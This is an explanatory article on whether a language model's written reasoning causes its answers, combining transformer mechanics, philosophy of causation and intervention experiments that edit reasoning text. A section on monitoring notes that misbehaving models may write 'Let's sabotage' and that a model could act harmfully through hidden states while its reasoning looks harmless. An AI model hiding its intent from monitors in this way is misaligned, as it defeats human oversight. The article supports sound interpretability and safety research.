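# Whether a Language Model's Earlier Text Caused Its Later Output

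## How text a model has written reaches what it writes next

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Many current models write some reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer a question. A model can write this reasoning first and still arrive at its answer some other way, though readers tend to take the reasoning as the basis for the answer. Finding out whether the answer depended on the reasoning takes experiments, and understanding those experiments requires knowing something about how one part of a model's output can affect the next.

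Suppose someone asks a model for 17 × 24, and it writes "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408" and then answers 408. The arithmetic is right and the answer agrees with it, but that doesn't establish whether the model answered 408 because it had written those steps.

### One token at a time

Models handle text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that takes a prefix, meaning all the text so far, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. In its example, the prefix is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "your" 0.15. A program then samples one token (draws it at random according to those probabilities), adds it to the prefix and runs the model again. If it draws "all", the most likely next token is "the",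 with a probability of 0.77.

A model that writes this way is autoregressive. Its prefix soon holds the user's question together with whatever the model has written since, and both feed the next prediction. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, put the loop in one line, with $S_k$ for the sequence after $k$ steps, $M$ for the model and $\oplus$ for "add to the end":

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

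They compare it to a person solving a problem at a whiteboard whose memory resets every ten seconds. Between resets the person can read the board and add a single word. Anything the person works out in one interval is gone by the next unless it is on the board or they can work it out again from what is there.

The random draw matters for later experiments. From the same question, the model might have written "17 × 25 = 425, 425 − 17 = 408" instead. The draw comes after the network has computed its probabilities, so it can affect later text only through the token it picks.

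### Inside the network

One run of the network over the prefix is called a forward pass. Nearly all current language models are transformers, an architecture that Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe in an earlier draft of the same textbook. A transformer's computation can be pictured as a grid with one column for each token position, where each column is a stack of 12 to 96 or more layers. The network turns the token into a list of numbers at the bottom of the column, and each layer revises that list. The list at one position and one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. The model computes its probabilities for the next token from the hidden state at the top of the last column.

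Columns exchange information through attention. At each layer the network computes three further lists from each position's hidden state: a query, a key and a value. To update position $i$, it compares the query at $i$ with the key at every position $j$ up to and including $i$, converts the match scores into weights $\alpha_{ij}$ that sum to one, and adds up the values $v_j$ in those proportions:

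$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

When the model is about to write the result of "340 + 68 =", it could attend mostly to the positions that hold 340 and 68. It could also attend to the 17 and the 24 in the question, which are still in the prefix.

The condition $j \le i$ is the causal mask. The word "causal" can mislead here, because in "causal mask" and "causal language model" it refers only to order: a position can attend to itself and earlier positions, but not later ones. The mask prevents later text from influencing earlier text. It allows earlier text to influence later text but doesn't guarantee that it will. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses graphs to make this point. The mask permits an arrow from every earlier part of the text to every later part, but a model may use all of those arrows or only a few on a particular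 task.

Attention weights alone do not show which earlier text affected a model's output. Researchers once treated attention as a built-in explanation of the output, but *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) cites several studies that cast doubt on this. A large weight means that a value went into the sum, but the output might have been the same without it.

Because the mask prevents later tokens from changing earlier columns, the software does not need to recompute those columns each time a token arrives. It stores their keys and values in the key-value cache, which *Beyond Speedup* (2026) describes as covering all past tokens at every layer. To write another token, the model computes one new column using the cached keys and values.

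### The token route and the hidden-state route

What happens at one position can therefore reach a later position in two ways.

In the token route, the sampled token becomes the input at the bottom of the next column. A reader sees everything passed on this way. Each column can pass on only a little information through this route, because its output is a single token from a fixed vocabulary.

In the hidden-state route, earlier positions affect later ones through the stored keys and values. These depend on the token at their position and on information that position took in from earlier ones, including the question. At the position where the model wrote "340", the hidden states may also carry information about the 24, or a partial result that the model never writes down, and later positions can use this information directly.

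The hidden-state route is limited because attention moves information to later positions and higher layers, never to lower ones. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) points out that a result from a late layer can get back to an early one only through the written text. A calculation with enough steps, each dependent on the last, must therefore pass through written tokens at some point. Two-digit multiplication may well be short enough not to need them.

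An experiment at Microsoft Research shows how much the hidden-state route can affect a model's later output. In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason in blocks and to write a short summary after each block, at which point the software deletes the block from the model's view. The summary's keys and values, which the model computed while it could still read the block, stay in the store. The researchers let an 8-billion-parameter model write each summary normally, then recomputed the summary's keys and values with the block gone. The words of the summary stayed the same, but accuracy on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, fell from 66.1% to 50.8%.

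So the model had been getting something from those hidden states that the summary's words did not supply. Lost information may not explain all of the 15-point drop, however. The model was trained only on summaries whose keys and values were computed with the block visible, so the recomputed ones may have hurt performance simply because they were unfamiliar.

Kontonis and colleagues also planted a random five-digit code in a block and trained a small classifier to recover it from the stored keys and values of the summary that followed. The summary's words had nothing to do with the code. The classifier got 65% of the digits right for the 8-billion-parameter model and 71% for a 32-billion-parameter one, where guessing gives 10%. It got 26.7% and 23.0% from the next summary, which the model wrote after the block was gone. It did no better than chance from a summary earlier than the block, as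 expected given the mask. These figures establish that the information is present. The relevant evidence that the model uses such information is the drop in the model's accuracy.

This is consistent with the view of Levy and colleagues that tokens are the only thing that persists from one step to the next and that the key-value cache contains nothing the model could not recompute from them. Recomputing the hidden states gives the same result as long as the whole prefix stays in place, but the Microsoft experiment removed tokens. The hidden states are not a separate memory, but they matter because they let the question, and any unwritten work on it, influence the answer without passing through the words of the reasoning.

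### Four ways to get the same page

With two routes available, at least four arrangements could produce the 17 × 24 transcript, and the page would look the same under each.

| Structure | Arrows | How the model comes to answer 408 |
|---|---|---|
| The text produces the answer | question → text → answer | It adds the 340 and the 68 that it has written |
| The question produces both separately | question → text; question → answer | It computes 408 from 17 and 24 in its hidden states, and the written steps play no part |
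| Both routes operate | question → text → answer; question → answer | The written steps and an internal calculation both favour 408 |
| The answer forms internally first | question → internal answer → text; internal answer → answer | Its hidden states hold 408 before the first step, and it writes steps that lead there |

In this example, as is common in real reasoning text, the last step already contains the answer, so the final 408 could be a copy of the 408 before it. The text would then have produced the final answer, but only in a trivial sense, and the interesting question would be whether the first 408 came from the written 340 and 68.

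Tan (2023), in *Causal Abstraction for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Arithmetic Word Problems*, raised early on the possibility that one process inside the model might produce both the reasoning and the answer, without the reasoning affecting the answer. Bao and colleagues later called this arrangement a common cause. They distinguished it from a causal chain, where the question affects the answer only through the reasoning text, and from full connection, where the question affects the answer both directly and indirectly through that text. In their fourth arrangement, isolation, neither the instruction nor the reasoning text affects the answer.

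Their scheme has no separate graph for a model that settles on an answer internally before writing, because all their variables are visible on the page. A follow-up paper, *Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025), treats this as a case of common cause, in which the text explains a belief about the answer that the model already holds. It seems worth distinguishing this from the case where the question produces the text and the answer separately. In that case, a model could write steps that come to 418 and then answer 408, whereas if an internal answer shapes the text, the steps will tend to arrive at that answer, through bad arithmetic if necessary.

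Similar tasks can have different causal arrangements. Fu and colleagues put random content into the reasoning text of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Its accuracy barely changed on addition, from 99.8% to 99.4%, but fell from 81.6% to 4.0% on multiplication. When they left the reasoning alone and added a hint at a wrong answer to the prompt, accuracy fell to 82.6% on addition but did not fall on multiplication. They class GPT-4's addition as common cause and its multiplication as a causal chain.

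The test does not fully support the label "chain". The researchers varied the hint but not the numbers in the problem, so the numbers may also have affected the answer directly. The researchers expect most models to do a mixture of reasoning and explaining.

### Text before an answer, after it, and before an action

Suppose a model is asked for 17 × 24, answers 408 at once and then, on request, explains that it multiplied 17 by 20 and by 4 and added the results. The explanation did not cause the answer because, as Tan notes, an autoregressive model can only use earlier tokens. The explanation could still be accurate if the hidden states went through something like those steps. It also becomes part of the prefix, so it can influence later output, such as the reply to a follow-up question about 17 × 25.

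Reasoning that comes before an answer is early enough to have caused it. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, whose experiments on edited reasoning set the pattern for much later work, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) warn that this temporal order "does not imply a causal one". They call reasoning post-hoc when the model generates it after the conclusion is fixed, and add that such reasoning may still be accurate.

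A plan written before an action raises the same causal question as reasoning written before an answer. Models now run commands, send messages and spend money, and many first write a few lines about what they intend to do. A model might write that it will delete a temporary file and then issue the command to do so. The plan could have led to the command, or the model might have issued the same command whatever the plan said. Actions add a complication because their results, such as error messages, enter the prefix and also influence later text.

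### Faithfulness, and why dependence matters

The accuracy of an explanation is usually called faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg define as how accurately the explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how the model made the prediction. They also argue that people cannot assess faithfulness by reading an explanation, since anyone who already understood the model's process would not need one. The steps for 17 × 24 are very plausible, but their plausibility is not evidence that they are faithful.

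Jacovi and Goldberg want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree that varies with the model, the task and even the individual input. That view seems to fit results like the GPT-4 ones better than Levy and colleagues' unqualified claim that reasoning text is not a faithful explanation.

An explanation written after an answer may be faithful, meaning that it accurately describes how the model reached the answer, without having caused it. Text can also cause an answer while describing the process badly, just as someone working at a whiteboard might use abbreviations that an onlooker would misread.

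Both properties matter to people who check a model by reading its reasoning text. Korbak and colleagues describe monitors, automated systems that read a model's reasoning and flag signs of intended misbehaviour. They report that misbehaving models often write what they are doing, in phrases such as "Let's sabotage". The *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls this ability to monitor reasoning fragile and recommends that developers measure it when they decide whether to deploy a model.

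Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why monitoring a model's written reasoning might work. On hard enough tasks, the model has to use the text because its layers can't do the whole calculation without it. On easier tasks, the model may tend to write its reasoning down even though it doesn't have to. In that case, it could carry out a harmful action through its hidden states while its text looks harmless.

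## What makes an earlier event a cause of a later one

When a barometer falls, a storm often follows a few hours later, because a drop in air pressure causes both. Philosophers have long used this case to test theories of causation. The 17 × 24 transcript could have a similar causal structure, with the question producing the written steps and the answer separately. A theory that wrongly counts the barometer as a cause of the storm would probably also count the written steps as a cause of the answer whenever they come first and agree with it.

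### Regular succession

David Hume gave the classic account in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), where he defined a cause as "an object, followed by another", such that anything similar to the first is always followed by something similar to the second. His reason was that nobody ever observes a tie between two events. Someone who sees one billiard ball strike another for the first time sees one motion and then a second. The observer comes to expect the second motion, and to call the first its cause, only after seeing many similar cases.

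So even for Hume, one sequence is not enough to establish a cause. Inferring a cause from sequence alone is the fallacy *post hoc ergo propter hoc* ("after this, therefore because of this"), and Hume calls it "an unpardonable temerity" to judge the whole course of nature from a single experiment. One transcript in which 340 comes before 408 is therefore only weak evidence that the first number caused the second.

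Collecting more transcripts is of limited help in showing whether a written step caused the answer. Suppose a model's answer matches its last written step in all of ten thousand transcripts. The step then fits Hume's definition of a cause, but the two would also match if the model worked out every answer twice, once on the page and once in its hidden states, and did both well. Similarly, if storms always follow a fall in the barometer, then by Hume's definition the fall causes them.

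Causation can also occur without regularity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) gives the example of the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. No general pattern links meteors to the extinction of dinosaurs, since there are no dinosaurs left for another meteor to kill.

The philosopher J. L. Mackie tried to repair the account by treating a cause as a necessary part of a group of conditions that together are sufficient for the effect. A short circuit, for example, burns down a house only together with other conditions, such as oxygen and the lack of a sprinkler. All of these together are sufficient for the fire, but the other conditions would not be sufficient without the short circuit. The short circuit is still not necessary for the fire, because an arsonist could have burned the house down instead. The written 340 could be a cause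 of this type. It leads to the answer 408 only if the model also has the 68 and adds correctly, and the model could have reached 408 without it by computing 17 × 25 − 17.

Mackie's version still has trouble with the barometer, as Papineau (1978) explains. An untampered barometer falls only when the pressure does, so its fall, together with enough water vapour and a few other conditions, is also sufficient for a storm. Later defenders reply that the barometer is redundant. Storms have other possible causes and barometers can fall for other reasons, so a complete list of what produces storms can include the pressure drop and leave the barometer out. This reply works only if every effect has at least two possible causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the most developed theories of this kind also can't both define causation in non-causal terms and handle the standard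 test cases.

### Screening off and prediction

Hans Reichenbach, in a book published in 1956 after his death, started from correlations instead of exceptionless patterns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) states his idea as follows. If events A and B occur together more often than chance would predict, then A causes B, or B causes A, or some earlier event C causes both. In the last case C makes each of them more likely, and once C is known, A and B are independent:

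$$p(A \cap B \mid C) = p(A \mid C)\,p(B \mid C)$$

The same equation has to hold when C is absent. Reichenbach described this by saying that C "screens off" A from B. Air pressure screens off the barometer reading from the storm. If the pressure drops but the mercury sticks, a storm is as likely as if the barometer had worked.

The entry gives probabilities for one of Reichenbach's examples. Two actors in a touring company eat at the same restaurants, where the food is bad one night in ten. Each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 after bad food and 0.1 otherwise, so each is ill on 17% of nights. If the illnesses were unrelated, both actors would be ill on 2.9% of nights, but both are ill on 7.3%. Among nights with bad food, knowing that one is ill gives no information about the other. If both are ill tonight, the probability that they had bad food is about 88%. So the principle can establish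 what tends to make the actors ill together without showing what happened tonight.

For a model doing multiplication, the difficulty of the problem could play the same role as air pressure. Hard problems tend to produce both wrong steps and wrong answers, so the two would be correlated even if neither affected the other. If the correlation vanished among equally hard problems, difficulty would screen off the steps from the answer. But screening off doesn't always indicate a common cause. If the question affects the answer only through the text, the text screens off the question from the answer because it lies between them in a causal chain. We need to know the order of events in time to tell these cases apart.

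The philosopher Nancy Cartwright objected with an imaginary factory whose process makes a chemical 80% of the time, at random, and releases a pollutant exactly when it makes the chemical. Starting the process is the common cause of both, but it does not screen them off from each other. Once the process has started, they appear together 80% of the time, whereas independence would give 64%. Clark Glymour replied that no such factory exists, which is a good answer if the principle is meant as a generalisation about the actual world. The objection is a little more realistic for language models, because they do contain a random step. Whether a model draws "17 × 20" or "17 × 25" affects everything it writes afterwards, so the question alone won't screen off one later line from another. But the drawn token is in the text, so researchers can count it as a further common cause.

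Economists often use a related test. Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, assumes that the future cannot cause the past and defines the rest by prediction. One series of measurements, Y, causes another, X, if

$$\sigma^2(X \mid U) < \sigma^2(X \mid U - Y)$$

Here U is all the information available beforehand, U − Y is the same information without Y, and σ² is the variance of the error in the best possible prediction of X. In words, Y causes X if leaving out Y's past makes X harder to predict.

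Nobody has all the information in the universe, so researchers choose a set of measurements. Granger warns that if the set omits something that causes both series, "spurious causality" can appear between them. A forecaster with records of only barometer readings and storms would find that the readings improve the forecast, so the barometer would count as a cause of storms under the test. Granger's remedy is to add more measurements. Once the forecaster includes an accurate record of the air pressure, the barometer readings should no longer improve the forecast.

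Researchers who study language models seem well placed to apply this remedy because they can record every hidden state, but a set that includes all of those states can be too wide. The network computes an answer from the hidden states at earlier positions, so once those are in the set, the words of the text add no information about the answer, even if they caused it. Under Granger's definition, a series counts as a cause only if it supplies information that no other series in the set contains. Including every hidden state could therefore make text that influenced the answer appear to have had no effect, just as leaving out the difficulty of the problem could make text with no effect appear to be a cause.

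### What would have happened otherwise

Hume followed his definition with what he presented as a restatement: "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". Lewis (1973) points out in *Causation* that this is a different and better idea. For Lewis, one event causally depends on another if it would not have happened without the other, and a cause is any event linked to its effect by a chain of such dependences.

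Whether one event caused another then depends on how we judge what would have happened. Lewis compares possible worlds, meaning complete ways things might have been. "If A had happened, C would have happened" is true if some world with both A and C is more like the actual world than any world with A but not C.

Lewis holds that if the barometer had not fallen, the storm would still have come, so the storm does not depend on the barometer. Supposing that the barometer failed is a smaller departure from reality than supposing that the pressure stayed up, in which case there would have been no storm. As a rule, he keeps history as it was until just before the event in question and then allows a small violation of the laws of nature.

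He also considers simply stipulating that causes come before their effects. He rejects this partly because it doesn't help with cases like the barometer, which falls before the storm without causing it. It also doesn't help determine whether reasoning text written before an answer caused that answer.

In the 17 × 24 example, the question is what the model would have answered if the run had been the same up to the 340 but the model had written 350 instead. This wouldn't break any law of nature, as long as 350 had some chance of being drawn. But because tokens are drawn at random, the model might answer 418 on some continuations from 350 and 408 on others, so there may be no single answer it would have given. Lewis limits his analysis to a deterministic world and admits that it may not work for every kind of causation outside one.

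Critics usually object that similarity between worlds is vague. Lewis agrees, but replies that causation is vague in the same way. Backup causes were a harder problem for him, because an effect need not depend on its cause if something else would have produced it anyway. He meant his chains of dependence to handle such cases, but in his later lectures, *Causation as Influence* (2004), he concedes that the simplest counterfactual analysis fails.

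### Changing one thing from outside

James Woodward's account, known as interventionism, replaces the comparison of worlds with an idealised experiment. Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, observes that fiddling with a barometer's dial is no way to start or stop a storm. Roughly, X causes Y if changing X in the right way would change Y. Most of the work goes into "the right way", and Woodward's survey of the subject, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, lists four conditions on an intervention that is meant to test whether X causes Y:

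1. The intervention alone sets X, cutting it off from its usual causes. A hand holding the barometer's needle does this, and so does software that overwrites 340 with 350.
2. It does not affect Y by a route that avoids X. Giving patients a drug breaks this condition if the act of treatment makes them feel better whatever is in the pill. A researcher who deletes the line containing 340 may break it too, because a shorter text gives the network fewer positions at which to compute.
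3. Nothing that brings about the intervention also affects Y by a route that avoids X. If someone watches the air pressure and sets the needle to match, storms will still follow a low needle. Similarly, a researcher who altered steps only in the hardest problems would find more wrong answers there in any case.
4. Every other cause of Y stays as it was, apart from those on the path from the intervention through X to Y. The question must still read 17 × 24.

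An effect is then a difference between two settings in the same background circumstances B:

$$Y_{do(x),B} - Y_{do(x'),B}$$

Suppose a researcher sets the first step to 350 in one case and 340 in the other, and lets the model continue. If the model always adds the written numbers, it answers 418 and 408, and the effect is 10. The effect is zero if it always computes the answer directly from the question. When the model samples its output randomly, the researcher compares the average answers in the two cases, or the probabilities of answering 408.

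Critics have called this account circular because it explains causation in terms of interventions and interventions in terms of causation. Woodward agrees that he has not reduced causation to anything else. But a researcher can check that an intervention was proper by knowing what brought it about and what else it affects, without already knowing whether X causes Y, so the experiment can still be informative. Another objection is that the account ties causation to what people can do, although nobody can move the moon to test its effect on the tides. The conditions for an intervention do not mention people, however, and a natural process can satisfy them.

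### Three levels of question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that distinguishes observing a variable's value from intervening to set it. $P(Y \mid X = x)$ is the probability of Y when we observe that X has the value x, and $P(Y \mid do(X = x))$ is the probability of Y when we set X to x. For example, observing a low barometer reading raises the probability of a storm, but forcing the needle down does not change it.

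| Level | The barometer | The 17 × 24 transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Are storms more common after the barometer falls? | Is 408 a more common answer when the text contains 340? |
| Intervention | Would forcing the needle down make storms more common? | If a researcher replaces 340 with 350, does the model answer 408 less often? |
| Counterfactual | The barometer fell today and a storm came. Would it have come if the needle had stuck? | In this run the model wrote 340 and answered 408. Would it have answered 408 if it had written 350? |

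*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* proves that data from one level almost always fail to settle questions at a higher level. People can sometimes draw correct causal conclusions from observations by adding assumptions about what causes what, but those conclusions are only as good as the assumptions.

Language models are unusual in that some of the differences between levels disappear. Beckers (2025) argues in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* that one can find out what a model might have answered to a different prompt by giving it that prompt. Nothing inside the model causes the prompt, so observing a prompt is equivalent to setting it. He also holds that the original run makes no difference, because each draw is a new random event. Other researchers disagree and use the Gumbel method to carry over the randomness of the original draws.

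Unlike the prompt, the written steps have causes inside the run, namely the question and the text before them. Across many problems, those causes can produce misleading correlations between the steps and the answer. If a researcher fixes the question and all the text before a certain token, only the random draw can vary, and it affects the answer only through that token. Observing the token (association) and setting it (intervention) then give the same probabilities for the answer, at least for tokens the model could have drawn. Those probabilities don't establish what this particular run would have done with a different token.

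### General and singular claims

"Reasoning text causes answers" is a general claim, unlike the singular claim "this 340 produced this 408." Lewis notes that a general claim of this form has at least three readings. It could mean that some piece of reasoning caused some answer, that every answer had some piece of reasoning among its causes, or that every piece of reasoning caused some answer. An experiment that finds an average effect over a thousand problems supports the first reading but may provide no evidence about the other two.

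An average also gives limited guidance about a single run. Suppose that replacing 340 with 350 lowers the share of runs ending in 408 from 100% to 70%. The step then matters in general, but someone with one original transcript can't tell whether its answer would have changed. Woodward restricts his 1997 account to general facts, partly because backup causes and multiple sufficient causes create difficulties for particular events.

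Either kind of claim can be about necessity or sufficiency, which need different experiments. To test whether the steps were necessary, a researcher can remove them and see whether the model still answers 408. To test whether they were sufficient, the researcher can put the same steps under a different question, such as 17 × 34, and see whether the model answers 408 there too. A model that copies the last line of the steps when they are present, and calculates internally when they aren't, would answer 408 in both experiments, so for that model the steps are sufficient but not necessary.

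### From a list of causes to an explanation

The causes of the answer 408 include the question, the 340, the 68, the model's training and the electricity supply. Anyone who explains the answer has to choose among them. Lewis remarks that people single out as "the" cause whatever is abnormal, under human control, good or bad, or just what they want to talk about, but he doesn't analyze the choice further. Mackie accounts for it with the causal field, his term for the background that a speaker holds fixed. Investigators of a house fire, for example, usually treat the oxygen as background and cite the short circuit as the cause.

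An output can have several causes in the same run, so a question about its cause is often easier to answer if it names an alternative output. If the question is why the model answered 408 rather than 418, it may be enough to say that the model earlier wrote 340 rather than 350. That doesn't explain why the model answered 408 rather than declining to do arithmetic, which is more likely due to its training. If the question is why it wrote digits rather than "four hundred and eight", the digits in the prompt are a good candidate.

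Woodward holds that an explanation should also let someone say how the outcome would have differed if things had been different. In his example, the textbook derivation of the electric field around a charged wire shows that the field depends on the charge and the distance, not on whether the wire is copper or iron. A comparable explanation of the answer 408 would identify which changes to the written steps alter the answer and which, such as writing "times" for "×", do not.

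An investigator also has to choose a level of description. The written 340, the hidden states at its position and the voltages in the chip could all count as causes of the answer under an interventionist test. Franklin-Hall (2016) argues in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem* that interventionism readily makes high-level factors causally relevant, but that its early versions give no reason to prefer them to physical detail. That reason probably has to come from the purpose of the inquiry. People who monitor a model by reading its text need to know what depends on the words, and a complete account of the voltages would be of little use to them.

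### What each account would license

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) finds that studies of the inside of language models often claim more than their evidence supports, by reporting associations in the language of interventions or counterfactuals. Its example is a model's refusal of harmful requests. If a pattern in a layer's hidden states predicts refusal, refusal can be read off from that layer, but it doesn't follow that the layer produces it. If changing the pattern changes how often the model refuses, the change has that effect under the conditions tested, but this doesn't show that the pattern is *the* mechanism of refusal. Claims about the written steps for 17 × 24 have similar limits.

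| Account | What someone would have to find | What they could then claim |
|---|---|---|
| Regularity (Hume) | The answer matches the last written step in every run observed | The model's answers agree with its steps |
| Common cause (Reichenbach) | Steps and answers are correlated, and no earlier factor measured screens them off | None of the measured factors explains the agreement away |
| Prediction (Granger) | The steps improve predictions of the answer beyond the question and the other measurements | The steps contain information about the answer that the other measurements lack |
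| Counterfactual (Lewis) | In this run, without the 340, the model would not have answered 408 | This 340 was a cause of this 408 |
| Interventionist (Woodward) | Replacing 340 with 350, under the four conditions, changes how often the model answers 408 | This step affects the answer in these circumstances |
| Third level (Pearl) | The same experimental result, plus an assumption about how this run's random draws would have gone | With 350 on the page, this run would have ended in 408 with such-and-such a probability |

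## Editing the reasoning text and watching the answer

The most direct way to find out whether an answer depended on the reasoning is to change the reasoning and let the model continue from the edited text. In other fields, observation alone is often a poor substitute for an experiment. For example, people who choose to take a drug differ in other ways from people who don't. With a language model, a researcher can avoid this problem by keeping the rest of the prefix fixed.

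### Setting a whole prefix and observing it

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, write down text generation as a causal model. Let $S_{i-1}$ be the question and all the text before token $i$. The network turns this prefix into a list of probabilities $D_i$, and a sampler uses some random noise $U_i$ to pick the token $T_i$:

$$D_i = f_D(S_{i-1}), \qquad T_i = f_T(D_i, U_i), \qquad S_i = S_{i-1} \oplus T_i$$

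The noise at each step is independent of the question and of the noise at every other step.

Suppose a run has reached the prefix made up of a question $q$ and reasoning text $c$. Everything the model writes from then on, including its answer $A$, depends only on that prefix and on the noise still to come. If the model wrote $c$ itself, we learn something about the earlier noise, because only some draws lead to $c$, but nothing about the later noise. If a researcher typed $c$ in, we learn nothing about either. The later noise has the same distribution in both cases, so the answer does too:

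$$P(A \mid q, c) = P(A \mid q, do(c))$$

Hidden states don't invalidate this, because the same prefix produces the same hidden states whoever wrote it. If the researcher changes the text, the network computes new hidden states from the changed text.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple case in which observing an action and setting it lead to different probabilities. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and an expert who knows which is which opens the right one. Anyone who sees the expert open box 1 knows that the prize is in it, but someone who opens box 1 at random finds the prize only half the time. The probabilities differ because the prize's location is a hidden common cause of the expert's choice and of what the chosen box contains. If the observer also knows the location, the two probabilities agree. A researcher with a model's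 full prefix is in that position, because the prefix was the model's only input when it wrote the text, and the model's weights are the same in every run.

With this equation, a researcher can compare the answers after two different texts and attribute any difference to the texts. The equation doesn't imply that the text affects the answer, because it also holds for a model that ignores its reasoning and gives the same probabilities for every $c$.

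### Where confounding comes back

Researchers often study how one sentence, or one kind of sentence, affects the answer across many problems, and seldom compare whole prefixes. The difficulty of the problem can then be a common cause, affecting both whether the sentence appears and what the answer is. *Mathematical Reasoning via Intervention-Based Time-Series Causal Discovery* (2026) gives a correction for this.

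For example, suppose half the problems are easy, and a model writes a line checking its work on 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. It gets 90% of the easy problems right and 30% of the hard ones, whether or not it checks. Runs with a check then end in a right answer 78% of the time and runs without one 42% of the time, although checking does nothing. The remedy is to compare problems of equal difficulty $D$ and then average over difficulty:

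$$P(\text{right} \mid do(\text{check})) = \sum_{D} P(\text{right} \mid \text{check}, D)\,P(D)$$

This gives 60% with the check, and the same calculation gives 60% without it.

Repeated runs on a single question can mislead in the same way. If the model copies 24 as 34 in its first line, that slip changes both the later lines and the answer. Holding the question and every earlier sentence fixed removes this problem. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) calls this condition exogeneity. A sentence's effect can still depend on the earlier text that the researcher holds fixed. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) therefore measures each step's effect twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with small random changes to their numbers. A step that repeats an earlier result might make no difference when the earlier steps are intact but a large difference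 when their numbers are changed.

Confounding can also return when a researcher replaces the text with a description of it, such as "the model believes the file is locked". Many different passages fit that description, and they differ in other ways that may affect what the model does. No single edit sets only the belief.

A tester who sees only a summary of the reasoning has a similar difficulty. The full text produced both the summary and the answer, much as the location of the prize affected both the expert's choice and its result. The summary can match the answer perfectly even if the sentences it summarizes had no effect on that answer.

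### Changing 68 to 78

In the running example, the model writes "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408". A researcher changes the first 68 to 78, deletes everything after it and lets the model continue. The deletion prevents the model from copying the old answer from the last step. If the model then adds 340 and 78, it gets 418. This is the target, the answer that the edit implies, and a flip to target is a change to exactly that value.

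A flip to target is better evidence than a change to some other answer. An odd line of arithmetic might disrupt the model so that it answers 398 or 4,018, which would show that the edit had an effect but not that the model had added the 78. The target answer, 418, is hard to explain unless the model added it. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) counts changes to any other answer separately, as disruption. The researcher also needs some unedited runs, to see how often the model answers 418 by accident.

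The stricter test, which counts only changes to the target answer, improves the evidence more when more answers are possible. On a question with four options, a model that switches to another option at random picks the target one time in three. On a yes-or-no question, every change is a change to the target, so the stricter test adds nothing.

Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, trained a small model (1.5 billion parameters) to do long multiplication digit by digit. They then replaced one intermediate number with a random one and worked out what the result should become. In one case, they changed a carried digit from 2 to 4 while the model was multiplying 8,493 by 7. The model then wrote 59,471 instead of 59,451, as the edit implied.

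The edit most often failed because the model took a shortcut. In 7,967 × 1,000, changing a carried digit from 0 to 9 altered the next digit as expected, but the model still gave the correct product, apparently by copying 7,967. So the model used its written digits in one line but ignored them in another. Zhu and colleagues had trained it on this one procedure, and it failed completely at four-digit multiplication without the written steps, so it may have depended on them more than a general-purpose model would.

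### Anthropic's four tests

Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic used a 175-billion-parameter model that the company had fine-tuned as an assistant. The model wrote 100 samples of reasoning for each question in eight multiple-choice sets. The samples averaged four sentences, which is short by current standards. The researchers then used a new user turn to ask for the single most likely answer.

In the truncation test, the researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence in turn and asked the model for its answer. In the mistake test, another model rewrote one sentence to include an error, and the original model continued from there. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2%. When the other model changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the original model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

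The table gives a score for each of the two tests. The score summarises how often the answer changed across all the places where the researchers could cut or alter the text. A score of zero would mean that the answer never changed.

| Question set | Truncation | Mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
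| MMLU (57 exam subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

Truncating the reasoning changed more than 60% of answers on AQuA and fewer than 10% on each of the three science sets. How much the answers depended on the reasoning was not closely related to how much it improved accuracy. On LogiQA the reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, yet answers depended on it more than answers on any other set did, except AQuA. On HellaSwag the reasoning made the model less accurate.

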